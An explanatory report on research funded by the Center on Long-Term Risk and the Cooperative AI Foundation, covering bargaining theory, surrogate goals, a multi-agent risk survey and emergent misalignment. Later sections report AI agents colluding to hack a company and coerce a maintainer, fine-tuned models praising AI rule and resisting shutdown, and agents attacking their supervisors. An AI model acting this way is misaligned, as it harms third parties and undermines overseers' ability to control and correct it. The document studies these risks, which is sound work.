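The preface to Clifton's research agenda, which predates CAIF, gives s-risks as CLR's reason for the work. That reason does not include the benefits that Dafoe and his co-authors emphasized, such as better coordination between people and machines. But Clifton's questions about commitment and bargaining overlap heavily with theirs. He had tried to choose topics that mattered especially for s-risks and that other AI safety researchers would also find valuable.

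A computer scientist funded by CAIF to study how agents learn to cooperate is doing what CAIF said it would pay for, and her results will be the same whatever the donor hopes to prevent. Charities usually raise money from people with different motives. A hospital doesn't need to tell patients that one donor gave out of religious duty and another because a surgeon saved his daughter. The utilitarian and the Hindu in Ord's example could print one leaflet promoting vegetarianism without deceiving anyone.

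A mission statement based on CLR's concern about s-risks would have misrepresented most of CAIF's board, because Dafoe, Hadfield and Horvitz had publicly given other reasons for wanting more cooperative AI. English law also requires a charity to benefit the public, which favors broad wording. CAIF's registered purposes are to advance education and research and to protect public safety and health.

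CERR's statement is easier to criticize because CERR was describing itself. Its later job advert asked applicants to share its suffering-focused ethics, which readers could not have guessed from the phrase "quality of life". A researcher who objected to such views, or who wanted to know who was shaping the field, would have had to learn about them from another source.

The difference in motives would matter most if it affected which projects got money. A donor who mainly fears threats would fund research on spite and coercion before research on traffic, while a donor who wants AI to help with climate change might fund the traffic research first. An applicant who knew only the foundation's mission could not tell which proposal the donor would prefer.

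### What the money paid for

CAIF was slow to start spending. It spent only about £92,000 in the second half of 2022, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history*. The staff and grant figures below come from CAIF's own accounts.

| Period | Income | Spending | Grants | Average staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2022 | £2.42 million | £0.09 million | £0.01 million | 3 |
| 2023 | £1.97 million | £2.35 million | £1.81 million | 5 |
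| 2024 | £2.37 million | £1.73 million | £1.03 million | 6 |

The Cooperative AI Foundation's (CAIF) first large grants, in 2021, helped set up two university laboratories, Vincent Conitzer's at Carnegie Mellon and Jakob Foerster's at Oxford. In 2023 CAIF committed far more than its $1.18 million target, mostly to American universities. The largest award that year was £392,695 to Stanford, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023).

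CAIF opened a new grant process in 2024 with four deadlines a year. It received more than 350 applications and funded three, for a total of £657,000, although it was willing to commit up to £1.57 million to new research. It ended the year with £2.7 million in reserve, enough for about a year and a half at that rate of spending. A lack of proposals it considered good enough seems to have limited its grants more than a lack of money. For 2025 it described more precisely what it wanted, asked only the best applicants for full proposals and added a track for early-career researchers.

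The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) published details of 12 grants made by the end of 2024, and the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) added five more the following July. These are some of them:

| Recipient | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | $500,000 | How people judge whether an agent is helping or hindering others |
| Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | Negotiation, deception and cooperation in large language models |
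| Michigan | $347,424 | Ways to measure how cooperative an AI agent is |
| Harvard | $233,264 | AI systems that serve a group whose members want different things |
| Harvard | $213,707 | AI support for negotiators in humanitarian crises |
| Bonn | €172,000 | When agents learn to cooperate although nobody designed them to |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | Whether training data makes a model more likely to become spiteful |
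| Uppsala | 639,830 Swedish kronor | How to measure AI systems' ability to coerce |

Only three of the 17 grants, all begun in 2025, are mainly about hostile behavior or threats to peace. They went to CLR, Uppsala, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the last for a study of how interacting AI agents could affect international security. The rest are ordinary academic work that Dafoe and his co-authors might have chosen without a suffering-focused donor, so there is little sign that CERR's motives narrowed the program.

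Michael Wellman's work at Michigan is a clear example of the overlap. CLR's grant fund paid for his research on bargaining agents in 2021 because it expected the research to help reduce s-risks. In 2024, CAIF supported him and a colleague with the aim of benefiting everyone.

The grant to CLR is harder to judge. Macroscopic supports both organizations, and CAIF's board has always included someone from Macroscopic. CAIF's rules require its trustees to decide on any grant above £50,000, so they had to approve this one. The subject fits the program, and external advisers sit on the committee that recommends grants. Still, CAIF would be easier to trust on this point if it published how it handles conflicts of interest.

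CAIF also spends money to attract researchers to the field. It offered its first PhD fellowships in 2024 and chose 16 fellows, of whom eight received full funding and eight received other help. The fellowships cost £278,142 that year. The second cohort has 14 fellows, chosen from 240 applicants (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 2026). Top candidates receive up to $40,000 a year.

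CAIF's annual summer school had about 50 students in 2023, 46 in 2024 and more than 65 in 2025. In 2024, 74 percent of the students said it had made them keener on a career in cooperative AI, though people who apply to such a school are likely to be keen already. CAIF holds separate retreats for senior researchers. It has also put a free course online, and an Indian organization used part of the course in a program on AI safety careers.

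CAIF has run two contests at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In 2023, entrants built agents for Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds in which agents have partly conflicting interests and must get along with unfamiliar partners. The contest drew 672 submissions from 117 teams competing for $10,000 in prizes. The 2024 contest used Concordia, in which language models act out scenes as in a tabletop role-playing game. It drew 878 submissions from 197 people, and 15 of their agents beat the organizers' best comparison agent.

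In *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025), CAIF called the early signs promising but acknowledged that it was too soon to judge the long-term effect of its grants, many of which had not finished.

### Other donors

CAIF depended almost entirely on Macroscopic in these years. In 2023 Macroscopic, then called Polaris, supplied 99 percent of CAIF's income as one installment of a four-year commitment of £8.95 million. The 2024 accounts list the commitment as $11.4 million, about the same sum, and that year's installment was $3 million. The rest of the original $15 million probably covers earlier payments. Since an installment arrived in 2023, the four-year commitment should end in 2026 at the latest.

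CAIF has been looking for money from other funders. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund contributed to a fellowship it started in Cape Town with AI Safety South Africa. In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) announced a much larger fund. ARIA is a British government agency that funds ambitious research, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supports the fund. Researchers could apply for up to $300,000, or up to $1 million for larger projects, and CAIF expected to announce the winners in autumn 2026. It did not disclose how much each partner was contributing. The money is for research grants, so it may do little to pay CAIF's own staff.

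None of these new partners is known for suffering-focused views, and an appeal based on s-risks would probably have attracted them much less. The broad mission may therefore be worth more to Macroscopic than a narrow one, if it brings in money that Macroscopic could never have raised by appealing to its own values.

In spring 2026 CAIF advertised for its first chief executive, whose duties would include "building a diversified funding base" (Cooperative AI Foundation's *Chief Executive Officer* (2026)). It chose Brigit Goebelbecker, who had worked on strategy at the British government's AI Security Institute, and she was due to start in October.

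### Collusion and coercion

The main objection to CAIF's aim is that the same skills that help AI systems cooperate can help them do harm. In the farm example, a deposit made promises believable, but it can also make threats believable. Suppose both farms are earning 3, and one system threatens to drain the reservoir, leaving both with nothing, unless its neighbor pays it 1. The neighbor can ignore this, because the first system would lose 3 by carrying out the threat. But if the first system has already handed over a deposit of 4, which it loses if it backs down, the threat is credible. After a refusal, it would end up with 0 by draining the reservoir and −1 by backing down. The neighbor then does better to pay, and if it refuses on principle, both farms end up with nothing.

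The two systems might also cooperate at other people's expense. If they agreed to grow less and charge more, for instance, their joint welfare would rise but their customers would be worse off. Joint welfare depends on whose welfare is counted, and two systems that cooperate perfectly may still ignore everyone else's. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond 2025), CAIF's own survey of the dangers, lists collusion as one of three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail, alongside conflict and failure to coordinate.

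Suffering-focused and other longtermists have somewhat different reasons to worry about this. CLR's fears center on threats, so a suffering-focused donor should be especially wary of research that makes commitments more binding. Longtermists who mainly fear losing control of AI may worry more about collusion, since AI systems that cooperate well with one another could be harder for people to supervise or shut down.

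CAIF concedes that understanding other agents also helps a system deceive them, and that a system able to commit to agreements can also commit to threats. It therefore aims for differential progress, which means supporting research that advances skills that raise welfare in many settings, faster than it advances skills equally useful for manipulating or disempowering others.

This principle is a sensible way to choose between two projects, but it does not remove the danger. A project that improves honest cooperation a lot and coercion a little shifts the balance in the right direction but still makes coercion easier. Whether that matters depends largely on whether AI companies would have developed the harmful skill anyway. If so, CAIF's grant adds little harm, and its rule of favoring work that nobody else is likely to do helps most with the beneficial skill. The principle is also hard to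 apply to commitment, where the beneficial and harmful skills may be the same. A funder then has to look at the institutions that govern who can use the skill and under what rules.

To compare the two kinds of progress, researchers also need to measure them. The Uppsala grant, to the peace researcher Sophia Hatz, is for developing tests of the abilities behind coercion. One 2026 fellow is studying how the inner workings of AI models allow them to coordinate secretly, and another is building decoy agents that try to draw other agents into collusion.

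Events in the past year have made the objection more concrete. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by CAIF's research strategist, Anderson, describes how a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company, and how Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code. Anderson concludes that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each one seems safe when tested alone. Better cooperation would not have helped the victims, because the agents were already cooperating with one another.

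CAIF's description of its purpose has changed accordingly. In its 2026 advert for a chief executive, it still promised to improve cooperative intelligence, but it also wanted people to be able to "understand and control the extent to which those AI systems cooperate". That includes stopping them from cooperating when they shouldn't. The $10 million fund also invites work on monitoring large populations of agents and testing the systems of identity, reputation and commitment that agents from different companies would use to deal with each other.

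## What did the research these organizations paid for find?

Much of the research supported by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) studies how AI systems with different goals could avoid fights that leave all of them worse off. Most of the results are mathematical, but one experiment tested the main idea in language models. A CAIF survey describes the wider dangers. CLR has also studied malevolent people and, more recently, how AI models become malicious.

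### Promises, programs and bargaining

The two farms that share a reservoir can make their promises believable by handing over deposits. AI systems may have another way, because one program can read another's code. Suppose each farm runs a program that pumps moderately if the other farm's program is identical and otherwise pumps as much as it can. Both farms then earn 3. If one farm switches to a program that pumps more, the other farm's program detects the change and pumps heavily too, and both earn 1. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium because neither owner gains by changing programs alone.

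This works because both farms prefer an obvious deal to what would otherwise happen. Many negotiations have several possible deals, and each side prefers a different one. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) imagine two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their employers. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, nobody meets and both employers get 0. This can happen if each assistant insists on its own employer's favorite slot because it expects the other to give way.

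More intelligence would not necessarily prevent this, because even extremely capable agents might start from different assumptions or take different shortcuts in their reasoning, according to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. Timing can also cause trouble. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on the subject describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before discovering that the demands are incompatible.

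### Aiming a threat at something harmless

In 2016, while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Caspar Oesterheld thought of a way to make such failures less harmful. Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a blog post the following year, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an agent so that threats will target that goal instead of what the owner cares about. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* compares it to a honeypot.

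Suppose a threatener demands 4 from a target. The target pays four times out of five and otherwise refuses, perhaps because it thinks the threatener is bluffing. If the target refuses, the threatener always carries out the threat, and the target loses 100 while the threatener loses 1. Now suppose the target, when deciding whether to pay, comes to treat some harmless event as just as bad as the threatened harm. The threatener threatens to cause that event instead, and would again lose 1 by carrying out the threat.

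| | Threat against the real goal | Threat against the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Target's real loss if it pays | 4 | 4 |
| Target's real loss if it refuses | 100 | 0 |
| Target's expected loss | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 100 = 23.2 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2 |
| Threatener's expected gain | 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.0 | 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.0 |

The target loses 20 less on average, because the substitute removes the harm in the one case in five that would have ended in disaster. The threatener loses nothing. The target still gives in as often as before, so the substitute does nothing to stop extortion. Suffering-focused donors have an obvious reason to fund this research if the 100 stands for a vast number of suffering beings, and symmetric longtermists have as good a reason if it stands for a ruined civilization.

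The arrangement can fail in several ways, and the most basic problem is credibility. Once the substitute is in place, the target's owner loses nothing if the agent refuses and loses 4 if it pays, so the owner would secretly prefer that it always refuse. A threatener who suspects this will go back to threatening the real goal.

CLR's agenda suggests compensating the threatener for a little doubt by reducing what the threatener loses when carrying out the substitute. If the threatener lost 0.5 instead of 1, they would prefer the substitute as long as the target refused less than about 22 percent of the time. The usual refusal rate is 20 percent, so this leaves very little room for suspicion.

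A substitute can also attract threats that nobody would otherwise make. Some threateners hold back because carrying out a real threat would ruin their reputation or provoke retaliation. If this raises one threatener's cost of carrying out a threat to 20, a real threat would earn it 3.2 − 4, or −0.8, so it would leave the target alone. Burning its own money might offend nobody and cost only 1, so the substitute threat would earn it 3.0. The target, which used to lose nothing to this threatener, now expects to lose 3.2. In the original example, a target would still be better off with the substitute unless threats became more than about seven times as common.

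The target could avoid this by choosing a substitute that is exactly as burdensome to the threatener as the real threat, but it often can't know how large that burden is. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem. Baumann wants the substitute to be neutral for the threatener, so that it neither rewards nor discourages threats, but still attractive enough for the threatener to choose it. Achieving both is hard if each side is unsure about the other.

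### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement does this no matter how the parties would otherwise have behaved, so they can accept it without first agreeing on who would have won. Oesterheld and Conitzer gave the first formal account in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*.

In their main example, geologists find oil in a desert between two countries. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to claim the desert or leave it to the neighbor, and whether to raise an army. Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does. If both send troops to claim the desert, they fight a devastating war. The parliaments trust their commissions but cannot predict them, so they cannot tell whether any particular division of the desert would be better than what the commissions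 would achieve.

The two parliaments can still do better if both forbid armies and tell their commissions to treat a clash between two unarmed claims as being as bad as war. The commissions then face the same choice as before, except that unarmed claims replace armed ones. A commission that would have yielded still yields. If both would have sent troops, they now send only their leaders, and nobody dies. Each parliament makes its instruction conditional on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone would invite invasion.

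Oesterheld and Conitzer have to assume that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Even then, deciding whether a game has a safe improvement of this kind is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem becomes much easier if the parties are allowed to invent new options that produce any mixture of the original outcomes.

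The second assumption is plausible for software that follows its instructions exactly. But a human commissioner who knows that no one can get hurt might bargain more boldly, whatever the instructions say. Oesterheld himself has also pointed out that an arrangement better than the default might still be worse than a third approach that nobody considered.

The parliaments also have no beliefs about how likely war is, though real negotiators usually do. A negotiator who expects to win may see little reason to accept a safer procedure. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore studied players who have such beliefs and try to maximize their expected payoff. The players' programs bargain as usual, check whether the result would waste value, and switch to a better outcome if both propose the same one. One scheduling assistant would still insist on slot 1 and the other on slot 2, but they would then detect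 that no meeting would take place and settle on slot 3.

They proved that, under certain assumptions, each player expects to do at least as well if it is willing to renegotiate up to a certain floor. The floor is the least the player could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. In the scheduling game the floor is 1 for each employer, the same as either would get by giving in completely, so players who follow the advice never do worse than if they had given in.

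The proof assumes that no player expects to be punished for being willing to renegotiate. It also assumes that the players choose their programs independently and can read each other's code precisely, which companies and governments may not allow. CLR has unpublished work suggesting that independent choices may not be essential. It has also found a flaw in one of the paper's algorithms, which offers the floor unconditionally and so encourages the other side to bargain harder. CLR thinks the flaw is easy to fix but has not yet confirmed this formally.

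Agents may also demand more from the start if they know a failed negotiation will do little harm, much as insurance can make drivers careless, and others may refuse to take part for that reason. CLR is considering two tests to check that an agent has not inflated its demands. An agent passes the first if it demands what it would have demanded had the other side refused the arrangement. It passes the second if it demands what it would have demanded had it known of the refusal in advance. An agent would pass the first test but fail the second if it asked for 60 percent of a pie whether or not the other side took part, but would have asked for only 50 percent had it known that the other side would stay out. CLR does not yet know whether an agent needs to pass both.

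Finally, several safe improvements may exist, and agents can disagree over which to use. The floor in DiGiovanni and colleagues' paper partly solves this.

More recent work has made these arrangements less dependent on players reading each other's minds or code. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) use token games, in which the players first play a harmless copy of their conflict, for example by writing choices on paper, and commit to act on the result. In their example, a version of Chicken, two players each dare or swerve, and both suffer if both dare. Player 2 can also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede unprompted, since swerving is always better for Player 2.

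| Result of the paper game | Payoffs without it (Players 1 and 2) | Payoffs with it | What the players then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots between both daring and both swerving |
| Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 4 |

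Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. No payoff falls and most rise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of commitment on randomly generated games and found that payments between players made safe improvements much more common and more valuable than earlier methods did. Such improvements exist in almost any game where the players' combined payoff is not fixed, provided outsiders are willing to bet on the result of the paper game.

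Someone still has to enforce the promises, but they only need to check afterwards whether each player did what the paper game required. They don't need to inspect how a player reached its decision, which matters if the decision was made in someone's head. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) focuses on commitments of this kind and argues that they are often possible.

### Who built the theory

Suffering-focused donors paid for a large part of this work. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says its grant fund gave Oesterheld $100,000 for his doctoral studies and Nathaniel Sauerberg $15,277 for time off from teaching. The fund also paid Sung En Chiang £2,000 to study cheating in safe Pareto improvements. Macroscopic and CAIF gave money to Conitzer's laboratory. But the US National Science Foundation sponsored the conference version of *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2021).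 A fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, supported Oesterheld's later research, including *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025).

Few people outside this circle have taken up the theory. The earlier papers on safe Pareto improvements that Sauerberg and Oesterheld list come from the two of them, Conitzer and CLR's staff. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed ideas to CLR's agenda, is the most prominent outsider connected with the work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had independently proposed something similar to surrogate goals, so without CLR the basic idea would probably still exist, though the proofs might have taken many more years.

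CLR also expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default. It worries mainly that people or early AI systems will rule them out by mistake, for example with a hasty commitment. In CLR's example, a developer forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. CLR would therefore allow the system to adopt surrogate goals without approval when it cannot reach any humans. CLR thinks this would add very little risk, but longtermists who mainly fear losing control of AI may not like an exception to that particular rule.

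### Teaching a language model to accept a decoy

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, ran what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They had GPT-4 write 101 short scenarios, which they then corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumors about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in the company's directory. In a second version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. In a third, it makes a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

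The researchers wanted a model to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as to the ordinary one, and to ignore the pointless one. They sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared four methods:

- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one;
- fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of the desired answers;
- a three-step procedure, in which the model checks for a substitute threat, translates it into the ordinary one and answers the translation in a fresh conversation;
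- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translating.

In the three-step procedure, the model decides how to respond without any information that the threat was harmless, so it has no reason to treat the threat more lightly. Fine-tuning matched the responses best, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse.

The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, to test whether the model would now waste effort on saving banknotes. The three-step procedure changed the model's choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points with step-by-step reasoning and by more than 10 without it.

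The results show that an owner can install a surrogate goal fairly precisely. They are weaker evidence that doing so would help, because the experiment had no threatener who could decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal. The target also had only two options, giving in or refusing, whereas a real business might respond to rumors with advertising. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat and others gave in to pointless threats as readily as to serious ones, so the researchers had to write prompts that produced more varied behavior.

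The models were also old. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, two years before publication. That model often refused to translate threats, which left usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

CLR paid for Filip Sondej's work on the experiment. OpenAI donated credits, Anthropic gave free access to its models, and CLR covered any remaining computing costs. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have used the method. The experiment would probably not have happened this soon without CLR, since nobody else is known to have tried one like it in the eight years after Baumann's post.

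CLR plans to test whether newer models endorse commitments that would rule out safe improvements, and whether giving them reading material on the subject helps. In its experience, current models mostly reason poorly about the concepts, even with plenty of background.

### CAIF's survey of multi-agent risks

CAIF has put more effort into showing a wider audience why groups of AI systems need study, mainly through *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. *Multi-Agent Risks*, published in February 2025, has 44 authors from about 30 institutions, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many universities. It sorts failures by the agents' goals and by what people want from the agents. Agents that share a goal can still miscoordinate, as two cars can when each expects the other to yield. Agents with different goals can come into conflict. Agents that people want to compete, such as the pricing systems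 of rival shops, can collude.

The survey also describes seven conditions that make these failures more likely.

| Risk factor | How it causes harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know things that others don't | Failed bargaining or deception |
| Network effects | Small changes in a few agents or connections alter the whole group | Errors that spread from agent to agent |
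| Selection pressures | Training and competition favor bad behavior | Hostile habits learned from human data |
| Destabilizing dynamics | Agents keep adapting to one another | Runaway feedback loops |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or use commitments to do harm | Threats and extortion |
| Emergent agency | A group gains abilities or goals that no member has | Dangerous collective goals |
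| Multi-agent security | Groups create new ways to attack and new weaknesses | Attacks by swarms of agents |

Hammond and his co-authors conclude that aligning each system with its owner is not enough, because owners have conflicting interests and small errors can add up across a network. Developers mostly test their systems one at a time, and Hammond and his co-authors want them to test groups as well. They also want researchers to learn from the regulation of financial markets and to develop secure ways for agents to deal with one another. They illustrate the dangers with real events, earlier research and some new experiments, including one on driving and one on agents that attack the systems supervising them. They do not claim to know how likely the worst cases are, and they say that finding out will take new methods.

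CLR's concerns are a modest part of the survey. Jesse Clifton, listed under CLR, was one of six organizers, and Oesterheld and Michael Wellman were major contributors. The survey covers coercion and extortion as one of three kinds of conflict, alongside military uses and social dilemmas like that of the two farms. It also suggests limiting AI systems' ability to make commitments. Such limits are in tension with safe Pareto improvements, which need strong commitments, but they would also make threats harder to believe.

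The survey has reached people with no known interest in suffering-focused ethics. *Colosseum* (2026), a paper on auditing collusion between AI agents, cites it, and CAIF has since found outside partners for its $10 million fund for multi-agent safety. Much of the underlying research would have happened anyway. Economists were already studying collusion between pricing algorithms in 2020, and computer scientists were studying hidden messages between language models. Anyone else would have been less likely to pay to bring these subjects together in 2025, since most AI safety funders still focused on single systems.

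### Malevolent people

In a 2020 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann warned about people who enjoy hurting others, or do not mind doing so to get what they want. Better bargaining would not remove this danger. They cited Hitler, Stalin and Mao as rulers whose narcissism, sadism or lack of conscience had probably made terrible events worse. Advanced technology might let a similar ruler control the whole world or hold power indefinitely.

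Althaus and Baumann made several proposals. Psychologists should develop tests of malevolence that people cannot cheat, since anyone can lie on a questionnaire. Institutions could then screen candidates for especially powerful positions. Political reforms could make it harder for malevolent people to take power. If parents begin to select embryos for traits such as intelligence, scientists should make sure that this does not also favor psychopathy. If it becomes possible to copy human minds into computers, the people in charge should choose the first minds to copy very carefully.

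It is uncertain how much a dictator's personality matters compared with ideology, economic crisis or weak institutions. If it matters little, keeping out one cruel leader will only make room for another from the same movement. Screening also produces many false positives when malevolence is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent and a test judges 90 percent of each group correctly. It would catch 9 of the 10 but also flag 99 harmless people, so more than nine in ten of those flagged would be harmless. A ruler could also use the test to discredit opponents. These problems mainly affect the screening proposal and hardly weaken the case for stronger checks on anyone who holds power.

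The essay came from the suffering-focused community. Althaus had co-written CLR's main introduction to s-risks, and Baumann co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering. CLR made malevolence its second focus area for 2021, though none of the 46 grants its fund has listed is explicitly about malevolent people. Macroscopic has since adopted a broader version of the concern that includes fanatics as well as sadists.

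Other longtermists have a similar worry, based on a different argument. In 2025, researchers at Forethought described how a small group could use AI to stage a coup, since a leader with loyal AI systems would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. This argument applies whether or not the plotters are cruel. Someone would almost certainly have written about AI and dictatorship without Althaus and Baumann, because global tyranny has long been a standard example of an existential risk. Althaus and Baumann's attention to personality is less common elsewhere in the longtermist literature.

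### Malicious models

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says it planned in 2021 to study how an AI system might come to prefer creating suffering, as part of its work on malevolence. At first it had little to experiment on. By 2024 language models were good enough for experiments, and CLR's fund gave Timothy Chan £9,000 to test whether they show a preference for punishing. CAIF later supported CLR's research on spite.

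The best-known result came in February 2025 from Jan Betley and seven co-authors, most of them from other organizations. Niels Warncke, one of three lead authors, gave CLR as his affiliation. CLR's fund had paid him £3,200 the year before to work with CLR staff until he began a fellowship there.

The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight they had selected, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent, which is a better guide to how the model would behave generally.

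In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many other ways. In a comparison run, a model was trained on the same insecure code, but the user in the training data said it was for a computer security class. That model did not become hostile, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

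CLR's staff followed this up later in 2025. Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as answers written to exploit a flawed scoring rule. The models then expressed wishes to rule as dictators and tried to avoid being shut down. Warncke and others found that if the training prompt openly asks for the bad behavior, the model is less likely to show it later when nobody asks. CLR's fund also gave Anders Cairns Woodruff $1,300 for research on the causes of emergent misalignment and ways to reduce it.

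The finding soon drew outside interest. OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that resembled a "toxic persona" and was stronger in the misaligned versions, and they could largely reverse the misalignment with a few hundred good examples. *Nature* published the original finding in January 2026. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule to try to teach the narrow task without causing the broad harm. No schedule they tried produced a clearly better-behaved model at the same level of success on the task. However, they could use the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would bring out bad answers.

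The finding matters to most AI safety researchers because a developer could damage a model's character by accident. CLR also cares because a spiteful AI system might keep people alive to suffer, whereas an indifferent one might destroy those who got in its way. However, fine-tuned chatbots that praise tyrants are weak evidence about what a far more powerful system would do, since they may only be imitating villains in their training data.

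Owain Evans's group in Berkeley led the original study. It noticed the effect by chance while testing whether models could describe their own behavior, and would probably have found it without CLR. CLR's influence is easier to see in the later work on remedies and in the attention to spite, which few other laboratories have singled out.

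## How does the Sentience Institute address animal advocates and longtermists at once?

The Sentience Institute, a small American nonprofit, mostly studies how people might mistreat beings whose interests they ignore. It applies moral circle expansion both to farmed animals, which suffer now, and to digital minds, which may one day exist in far greater numbers. Its work is therefore relevant to both animal advocates and longtermists, but neither group has given it much money. The institute received $714,420 in donations from 2020 to 2024, less than the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) sought for 2024 alone.

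### From farmed animals to digital minds

Jacy Reese and Kelly Witwicki, who now both use the surname Anthis, launched the institute in June 2017. In the Into AI Safety interview *Thinking Through "Digital Minds" w/ Jacy Reese-Anthis*, Jacy said he had studied neuroscience and considered poverty, animals and AI as causes before he took a job at Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities. Kelly had been director of communications at Sentience Politics and was the institute's executive director for its first three years.

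The institute shares its origins with CLR. Both of the institute's founders had worked for Sentience Politics while it was still a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). In 2017 Sentience Politics split into two groups. One kept the name and the plan for a Swiss ballot initiative, and the other became the Sentience Institute, which EAF gave a seed grant of $60,000, according to EAF's *Update on the future of Sentience Politics*.

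A vegan news site covered the Sentience Institute's launch under the headline *New Think Tank Aims to End Factory Farming Worldwide* (LIVEKINDLY). But the founders already wanted society to consider all sentient beings regardless of species or "substrate", the material a mind runs on. The word "substrate" covers AI, which readers interested in farming could easily have missed.

In their launch announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, the founders argued that farmed animal advocacy needed research on strategy because it was changing fast, as companies gave up caged eggs and new plant-based meats went on sale. In 2021, a staff member said more frankly that the founders had not expected to raise much money for work on artificial sentience, and that nobody was doing several animal studies that people had long discussed. By 2021, other groups had taken up farmed animal research, while almost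 nobody was building a field around artificial sentience.

The institute added artificial sentience as a second area in late 2020 because of how common artificial minds may become (Sentience Institute, 2021). By late 2022 its main focus was digital minds, which it defines as digital systems that appear to have mental faculties such as reasoning, emotion and agency. Because of the word "appear", the institute can study how people treat chatbots without first deciding whether chatbots feel anything.

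### The argument for a wider circle

*Moral circle expansion* (Anthis and Paez 2021), a paper in the journal *Futures*, sets out the institute's case. Anthis (2021) called the paper a foundation of the institute's research. Michael Aird reconstructed the underlying argument in a draft research proposal. The argument adds to longtermism the claim that most future happiness and suffering may be experienced by beings that people would, by default, care little about. If people can widen the moral circle now, and if it stays wide, they might prevent something like factory farming on a far larger scale.

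Work on animals can contribute to this only if concern spreads from one group to another. Anthis and Paez present evidence that caring more about some outlying groups makes it easier for individuals and societies to care about others. They recommend sentience as the test for inclusion because people are unsure which moral criteria are right. They also discuss the risk of expanding the circle too far, for example by spending resources on machines that feel nothing.

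Their wording helps the argument reach both groups. They begin with beings that suffer serious harms, then call the prospect of such harms to an astronomical number of future beings an existential risk. Many suffering-focused readers would call that prospect an s-risk.

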